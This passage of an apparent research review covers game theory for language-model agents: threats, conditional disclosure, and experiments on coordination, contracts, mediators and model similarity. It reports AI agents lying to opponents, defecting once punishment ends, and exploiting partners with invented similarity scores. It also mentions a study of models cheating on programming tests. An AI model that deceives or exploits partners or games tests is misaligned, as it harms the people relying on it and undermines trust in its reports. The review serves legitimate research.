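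In the example, a Threatener that knew Target's belief was 10 per cent wouldn't bind itself. The agents don't have to agree about what Threatener can do, as long as Threatener knows what Target believes. Learning Target's belief is a smaller problem than finding a common prior, but it is hard to do by asking, because Target has an incentive to understate it.

Clifton replied that developers can coordinate so that their agents do know the important facts about each other. Clifton also argued that the formal model might reveal practical methods and less obvious problems, and that it shows people who trust Bayesian reasoning that such reasoning doesn't remove the difficulty. Shah's description covers more cases, including partners that don't play any equilibrium, but Clifton's identifies which beliefs developers would need to coordinate on.

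### What AI agents infer about their partners

In *Hypothetical Minds*, Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024) used four games to test an early system of the same name, built to infer what its partners were doing. A language model writes several hypotheses about another player's strategy, goals or skill and uses each one to predict what that player will do next. Each hypothesis has a score, which moves 30 per cent of the way toward 1 after a correct prediction and toward −1 after a wrong one. The agent relies on a hypothesis once its score reaches 0.7. If the score starts at 0, this takes four correct predictions in a row, and a single wrong one always brings it back below 0.7.

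Across 30 scenarios with unfamiliar partners, the system beat other language-model agents in most cases. It also beat reinforcement learners in three of the four games, even though they had trained for a billion steps or more. But a hypothesis can predict an agent's behavior correctly and still be wrong about the reason for it. "It will enter because it wants A" and "it will enter because it has nothing better" both predict entry, so both would gain the same score, and only the entrant's next choice would distinguish them.

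*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested whether 28 language models could act on what others know. In a text game, characters move objects between containers while others enter and leave the room. One character must then name what is in a container, and a correct answer earns its team a point. Before that, the model can tell another character something or ask a question, either of which loses half a point, or it can do nothing. It should tell a teammate who has outdated information, and ask when it has been out of the room and may have missed a change.

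Models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance when they had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. Under the same condition, several newer models matched people at tracking what a teammate knew, but none did notably better than chance at recognising that they might be missing something themselves. When models could write out their reasoning, the best were nearly perfect at everything tested.

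Ackerman ran two further tests to find out why the models failed without reasoning. When the instructions listed what each character knew, average accuracy in scenarios about the models' own ignorance rose from 53 to 92 per cent, so they understood the rules. When asked directly about a teammate's false belief, models answered correctly 99.7 per cent of the time, but they had chosen the right action in only 64 per cent of the scenarios that required telling true beliefs from false ones. An agent that can describe its partner's beliefs when asked may therefore still fail to use them when choosing an action.

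Agents' difficulty recognizing their own ignorance is most relevant when options are hidden. A second agent may infer too much from the first agent's decision to enter if it doesn't notice that it has never seen the first agent's alternatives. In El Mir and colleagues' experiments, agents also cooperated more when nobody had told them whom they couldn't hear.

Neither Cross and colleagues nor Ackerman varied what a partner could have chosen. The forward-induction experiment proposed earlier could include a condition in which the second agent knows that the option is worth either 0.5 or 2, but not which. A model that picks A as often in this condition as when it knows the forgone option was worth 2 isn't accounting for its uncertainty about the option's value.

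### Revealing information on conditions

If hidden information causes the trouble, agents could reveal it, but they may have good reason not to, because a rival can exploit what it learns. And an agent that can gain from a false claim will make one. In Ackerman's game, models that reasoned in writing were also much better at choosing when to lie to an opponent.

Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 10, and a war would lower each one's payoff by 2. The first country is either strong, with an 80 per cent chance of winning, or weak, with a 40 per cent chance. Its expected payoff from war is therefore 6 if it is strong and 2 if it is weak. The second country thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the first is strong, and it makes a single offer.

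If the second country offers 6, it always avoids war and keeps 4. If it offers 2, it keeps 8 when the first country is weak, but when the first country is strong, the offer leads to a war that is worth 0 to the second country. The first country is strong three times in ten, so offering 2 gives the second country an average of 5.6. This is more than 4, so it offers 2, and the countries go to war three times in ten.

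A strong country could prevent this by opening its bases to inspection. But suppose the inspection also showed the second country how to defeat it, cutting its chance of winning to 40 per cent. War would then be worth only 2 to the strong country, and the second country could still offer it 2. The strong country would do better to keep its secrets and fight.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, propose that agents commit to reveal private information only if the other side has made suitable commitments. Here, the strong country would open its bases only if the second country had already committed to offering 7 to a country that proves its strength. The strong country then gets 7 instead of 6. A country that offers no proof must be weak, and it accepts 2. The second country's average rises from 5.6 to 6.5, and there is no war.

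DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for such commitments. It gives conditions under which agents can, without a mediator, reach outcomes that are efficient given all of their private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton also show how programs can implement the scheme so that no agent could gain more than a small amount by switching programs.

The scheme requires agents to be able to prove that what they reveal is true, and to check each other's commitments before revealing it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that this may require agents to expose their strategies or source code, which may be impractical, and that different developers' implementations may not work together. The deletion technology in *Conditional Recall* could reduce the risk that agents exploit what they learn. Schlegel and Sun imagine generals who inspect each other's weapons, agree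 on how the war would have ended, and then forget what they saw.

Like other folk theorems, this one shows that good outcomes are possible without determining which one the agents will reach. Any offer between 6 and 10 would give both countries at least as much as a war with a strong opponent, so they could still disagree about the terms. An agent also can't ask for proof of an ability it has never thought of.

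Proof can also help an agent that makes threats. If Threatener could show Target that it had bound itself, Target's belief that the threat was binding would rise from 10 to 100 per cent. Target would give in and lose 20, which is better than losing 100 but worse than never facing a binding threat. As with other commitments, Target could protect itself by closing the channel for such proof beforehand and letting Threatener know.

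## Where language models break the theory's assumptions

Game theory assumes that a player who has worked out what its partner will do acts on that knowledge. It also assumes that only payoffs affect a player's choice, that a player's strategy stays the same long enough for others to learn it, and that each player chooses independently. Language models depart from all four assumptions, though some of these departures help them coordinate.

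### Predicting a partner without adapting to it

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play ten rounds of the battle of the sexes, in which a player gets 10 points for matching on its own favourite option and 7 for matching on its partner's. One partner was a program that alternated between the two options, as people often do in this game. GPT-4 picked its own favourite every time, so the two matched in only half the rounds. It earned 50 points but could have earned 85 by following the alternation.

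GPT-4 could predict what the program would do next but didn't use the prediction. It coordinated better when asked to forecast its partner's move before choosing its own. This also improved coordination with human partners, who more often believed they were playing with another person.

Insisting can make sense if the partner might eventually give way, but this program never did. GPT-4 could also use a forecast when doing so meant taking more for itself. When researchers told it that its partner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma would betray once and otherwise cooperate, it betrayed in every round, which earned it the most points.

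GPT-4 and the other models in the study (two earlier GPT models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B) are now old. Newer models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, so they can make the forecast without being asked. Their mistakes also differ. In *Beyond Successful Play*, models chose well far more often when given correct forecasts than when they relied on their own, so bad forecasts caused most of their errors. Ackerman's tests suggest that the older problem returns when newer models must answer without writing out their reasoning.

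Understanding a game doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Cobben and colleagues asked models to name the type of game behind a scenario and find its equilibria. GPT-5.2 named the right game 96 per cent of the time and found the equilibria 87 per cent of the time, but two copies of it both hunted stag in only 31 per cent of stag hunts. Llama 3.3 70B scored 72 and 47 per cent on the same tests, but its copies both hunted stag 84 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2's caution isn't a mistake under the theory, because both players hunting hare is also an equilibrium.

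### Stories, numbers and labels

The scenarios in that study are stories about AI risks that GPT-5.1 wrote from entries in a public database. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Each model reads the story twice, once from each side, and recommends an action each time without learning who the other party is. The researchers combine the two recommendations into an outcome and score it by the total payoff.

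Cobben and colleagues report that 76 per cent of outcomes in the 317 stag hunts were equilibria. Both sides hunted stag in 57 per cent of the games, which implies that both hunted hare in 19 per cent. The remaining 24 per cent were mismatches or, in a few cases, unusable answers. Individual models failed in different ways. The last column below gives each model's results when the researchers removed the story and showed only payoffs for "Action A" and "Action B".

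| Model | Both stag | Both hare | Mismatch | Both stag, payoffs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 3% | 12% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 8% | 8% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 19% | 11% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 42% | 27% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26% | 30% | 44% | 32% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% | 49% | 31% | 37% |

Removing the story made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to reach the better equilibrium and Llama 3.3 70B much less likely. A developer who tests an agent on a table of payoffs therefore can't assume it will behave the same way in a realistic situation, or even predict which way its behaviour will change.

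In the battle of the sexes, most models coordinated less often when the story was removed. Claude Opus 4.5 matched its copy in 68 per cent of the stories but in only 11 per cent of the bare games, far below the 37.5 per cent that the mixed equilibrium gives with this report's payoffs. Each copy probably picked its own favourite. The small Llama 3.2 3B matched in 94 per cent of the bare games, apparently because it chose the same label whatever the payoffs. It also failed every bare game in which one option was plainly best for both sides.

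A defender of the theory could reply that payoffs are supposed to include everything a player cares about. A story about autonomous weapons may raise concerns about civilians that a table of numbers leaves out, in which case the model is playing a different game. This could explain why two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 both cooperated in 98 per cent of the prisoner's dilemma stories but never in the games without a story.

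This reply is weaker against another test, which kept the story and added the numbers. The story already described how good each outcome was for each side, but adding the numbers made models choose more selfishly. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, the rate of socially best outcomes fell by 10.6 percentage points on average, and equilibrium play rose by 7.7 points. The effect was strongest in the GPT-5 family and a few other models, whose success rates fell by 15 to 30 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed.

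The order of the options also affected the results, although it has no bearing on anyone's welfare. In 180 scenarios where both sides only had to match and neither option was better, models succeeded 85 per cent of the time when the payoffs were shown. Listing the options in random order lowered this by 10.5 points. GPT-4o fell to 52 per cent, about chance, while GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 3 to 6 points. As in the focal-point experiments, some models were relying on both sides seeing the options in the same order.

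### Telling a model that a contract exists

Cobben and colleagues then tried to improve the outcomes by adding a sentence or two to the scenarios. They tested five additions on six models, each in four wordings. A model might read one of the following:

- The other party has sent a message saying that it will take the cooperative action.
- The other party has signed a binding contract to take that action.
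- Both parties have signed a contract that penalises anyone who doesn't take it.
- The other party will pay the model's side for taking it.
- A respected mediator has recommended taking it.

Without any of the five additions, these models reached the socially best outcome 62 per cent of the time. Adding the mediator raised this by 31 percentage points, the largest increase, while adding the contract binding the other party raised it by only 3.

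That contract did so little partly because it backfired in Chicken, where it raised the share of scenarios ending in a crash from 6 to 38 per cent. The message raised it to 26 per cent. Each agent read that the other was bound to yield, which made insisting its best reply, and often both insisted. If the contracts had actually bound them, both would have yielded. The same kind of contract should help in the stag hunt, where the best reply to a committed partner is to join in.

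A prompt like this can test how a model responds when it believes its partner is committed. Nobody negotiates or enforces anything, so the prompt can't test whether agents would agree to a contract, write clear terms or keep to them. The experiments by Tewolde and colleagues and by Wyse and colleagues are better evidence on those questions because the agents proposed and signed contracts that changed their payoffs.

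The mediator's success mostly reflects how readily models defer to a trusted adviser, because the researchers had described the mediator as respected and its advice as good for the wider system. In Chicken, an agent should follow advice to yield only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to insist. If it expects the mediator to have told both sides to yield, it does better by insisting. Models that yielded anyway acted against their own side's interest. A model that defers so easily could be steered by someone who only pretends to be a mediator. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the mediator made the moves itself for agents that delegated to it.

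### When a developer updates the model

Agents that learn from experience need their partners' strategies to stay the same for a while. Kang's convergence theorem, for example, requires the partner's true strategy to be among the possibilities an agent considers from the start. But developers replace models every few months, and an agent may not know that the model behind its partner has changed.

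Affonso's comparison of 25 models shows how much replacing one model with another can matter. The table gives the share of cooperative choices across ten games, including several versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Models in the same row played with the same kinds of partners.

| Model line | Cooperation, from older to newer |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, small | GPT-4o Mini 50%, GPT-4.1 Mini 39%, GPT-5 Mini 6% |
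| OpenAI, large | GPT-4.1 54%, GPT-5.3 23%, GPT-5.4 48% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8%, Gemini 2.5 29%, Gemini 3 57% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56%, Gemini 3.1 36% |
| Anthropic, Opus | Claude 4.5 70%, Claude 4.6 72% |

Affonso emphasises that OpenAI's models became less cooperative while Google's became more so. Among the larger models, though, GPT-5.4 regained most of the cooperation that GPT-5.3 had lost, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than its predecessor. The changes are large, but they don't form a trend that would help predict the next version's behaviour.

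Newer models didn't clearly get better at coordinating or competing. Coordination scores varied little across the models, and an index of competitiveness stayed between 0.28 and 0.38. However, the coordination score doesn't reliably measure skill at coordinating, because it counts any round in which two players match. In a stag hunt, two players who both choose the hare score as well as two who both choose the stag, the better outcome for both. The score also includes matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by not matching.

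The nine largest models played only with scripted partners, such as a program that always picks the same option, and never with each other. They played each combination of game and partner once. A model can learn to match a fixed program and still fail to coordinate with another model that is trying to adapt to it.

The stag hunts run by Cobben and colleagues do distinguish between the two equilibria, and OpenAI's newer models did worse in them. Two copies of GPT-4o both hunted stag in 72 per cent of the stories, compared with 55 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 31 per cent for GPT-5.2. When given only the payoffs, without a story, the three models were much closer, at 43, 47 and 40 per cent. The newer models seem to differ from GPT-4o mainly in how they respond to the story.

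A model's behaviour can also change within a single game. When the last round was known in advance, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 per cent of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth, when nobody could punish it any more. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56 per cent of the time in the ninth round and 57 per cent in the tenth. Gemini 3 Pro may have been following one consistent plan, but a partner that had seen only the first nine rounds would have had little warning that it would stop cooperating.

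None of these studies tested the leading models of December 2026. The newest models Affonso tested included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Cobben and colleagues tested older ones. Vaid tested the more recent Claude Opus 5.5, but the experiments were about cheating on programming tests. Cooperation has risen or fallen by 20 points or more from one model version to the next, so these results are weak evidence about how the current models would play.

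### When copies choose alike

Nash equilibrium assumes that if one player changes its strategy, the others keep theirs. This assumption is harder to defend when both players run the same model. In the stag hunt stories, GPT-5.2 chose stag about 45 per cent of the time. If its answers for the two sides had been independent, they would have matched in about half the scenarios, but they matched in 73 per cent. Some of this agreement arises because both sides read about the same situation, which could push any two readers toward the same choice.

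Decision theorists have long disputed whether an agent should take such agreement into account. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier to explain mediators, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If the partner cooperates with a fixed probability p, cooperating earns 2p on average and betraying earns 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so betraying is better by 1 whatever p is.

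Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its partner will reach the same decision as it does, and that otherwise the partner picks at random. If the agent cooperates, it should expect its partner to cooperate with probability 0.9, so cooperating earns 1.8 on average. If it betrays, that probability falls to 0.1, and betraying earns 1.2 on average. An agent that follows evidential decision theory treats its own choice as evidence about its partner's, so it cooperates. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its choice brings about, and choosing to cooperate doesn't cause the partner to cooperate.

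Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, argue that evidential reasoning comes naturally to AI agents built on language models. Such models learn to predict sequences that include their own actions as well as other agents'. An agent built on one can treat itself as part of the world it is predicting, and it can be uncertain about how it makes decisions. If it infers that its partner behaves as it does, considering cooperation leads it to expect its partner to cooperate too. Agents that planned this way consistently settled on cooperation in simple social dilemmas where standard theory predicts betrayal. The researchers propose replacing Nash equilibrium with what they call embedded equilibrium, which allows for this link between an agent's choice and its predictions about others.

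The idea builds on *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), in which agents hold beliefs about universes that contain both themselves and their surroundings. Their predictions become accurate over time if their beliefs satisfy a version of the "grain of truth" condition that Kalai and Lehrer used for ordinary learners.

Accurate predictions don't settle which outcome the agents reach, though. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) uses a version of embedded equilibrium in which agents can believe anything about the results of actions they never take. Two agents that always cooperate might each believe that betraying would lead the other to betray too, while two that always betray might each believe that cooperating would make no difference. Neither pair ever tests these beliefs, so both are stable, and the problem of choosing an equilibrium remains.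 Clark and colleagues' learners could likewise keep false beliefs that they rarely had a chance to test.

There are also practical reasons to treat choices as independent. Two copies of a model may have different owners and instructions. A partner that has behaved similarly so far may stop doing so when it matters most, as Gemini 3 Pro did in the final round. And once an agent knows what it will choose, making the choice gives it no new evidence about its partner.

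### What models do when told they are similar

Without any information about their partner, current models behave as if their choices and their partner's were independent. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested nine models in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and all except the old GPT-4o defected almost every time. The researchers then told each model how similar its partner was, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, completing the switch between 60 and 80 per cent.

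The other three models did not follow this pattern. GPT-5.4 mini betrayed its partner at every score, and its written reasoning tended to treat the partner as a separate decision-maker. At a score of 80 per cent, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time, but it never cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. The models that cooperated did so largely out of self-interest, since their reasoning often mentioned their own payoff and rarely the total for both players.

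The models were less sensitive to whether the score was meaningful. According to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Gemini and Claude responded even to scores based on random noise, and three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Describing the score as a measure of difference instead of similarity made some models cooperate less. An agent could invent a high similarity score to exploit a partner that responds to meaningless ones. Even a genuine score can mislead. When Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini are both told that they are 100 per cent similar, Gemini cooperates and GPT defects.

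Similarity may also affect how models behave when nobody mentions it. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* compared 276 pairs of models across eight games and found that, even after accounting for differences in performance, pairs with more similar internal representations cooperated more but produced less novel ideas. Models with similar training may share a tendency to cooperate, so the result doesn't establish that they reason about being alike.

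### Similarity in the three games

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* also proposes an equilibrium concept for similar agents. An agent that considers changing its strategy assumes that its partner will make the same change with probability b and otherwise keep its current strategy. If b is 0, this gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium. If b is 1, the agents choose whichever shared strategy is best for both.

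Suppose two hunters both hunt hare and get 2 each. A hunter that considers switching to stag expects 4b. When b is above 1/2, this is more than 2, so hunting hare is no longer stable. Hunting stag is stable at any b, because switching to hare earns at most 3. The next table applies the same idea to all three games and gives each agent's expected payoff when both use the same strategy.

| Game | b = 0 | b = 60% | b = 100% |
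|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt (without randomising) | 2 or 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Chicken | 1.5 | 1.97 | 2 |
| Battle of the sexes | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1 |

In Chicken, each agent insists half the time when b is 0, one time in eight when b is 60 per cent, and never when b is 100 per cent. Agents that expect their partners to copy them have less reason to insist, because insisting would probably lead to a collision.

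Larger groups need more similarity to cooperate. In the four-player hunt described earlier, where a successful stag hunt pays 10 and a hare pays 3, a hunter that switches to stag needs all three others to switch too. Its expected payoff is 10b³, which exceeds 3 only if b is above about 67 per cent. With two players and the same payoffs, the threshold is 30 per cent. Cooperation based on similarity was likewise much harder for the models when more than two were playing.

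Similarity helps least in the battle of the sexes. Two exact copies fail to match if both pick their own favourite or both concede. Their best shared strategy is to choose at random, which produces a match half the time and an average payoff of 1. Differences between agents can help. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the match rate in these scenarios rose by 6 points on average, and by 22 points for GPT-5.2. Copies would do better still with a rule that treats them differently, such as giving the agent listed first its favourite, or with the shared coin toss described earlier.
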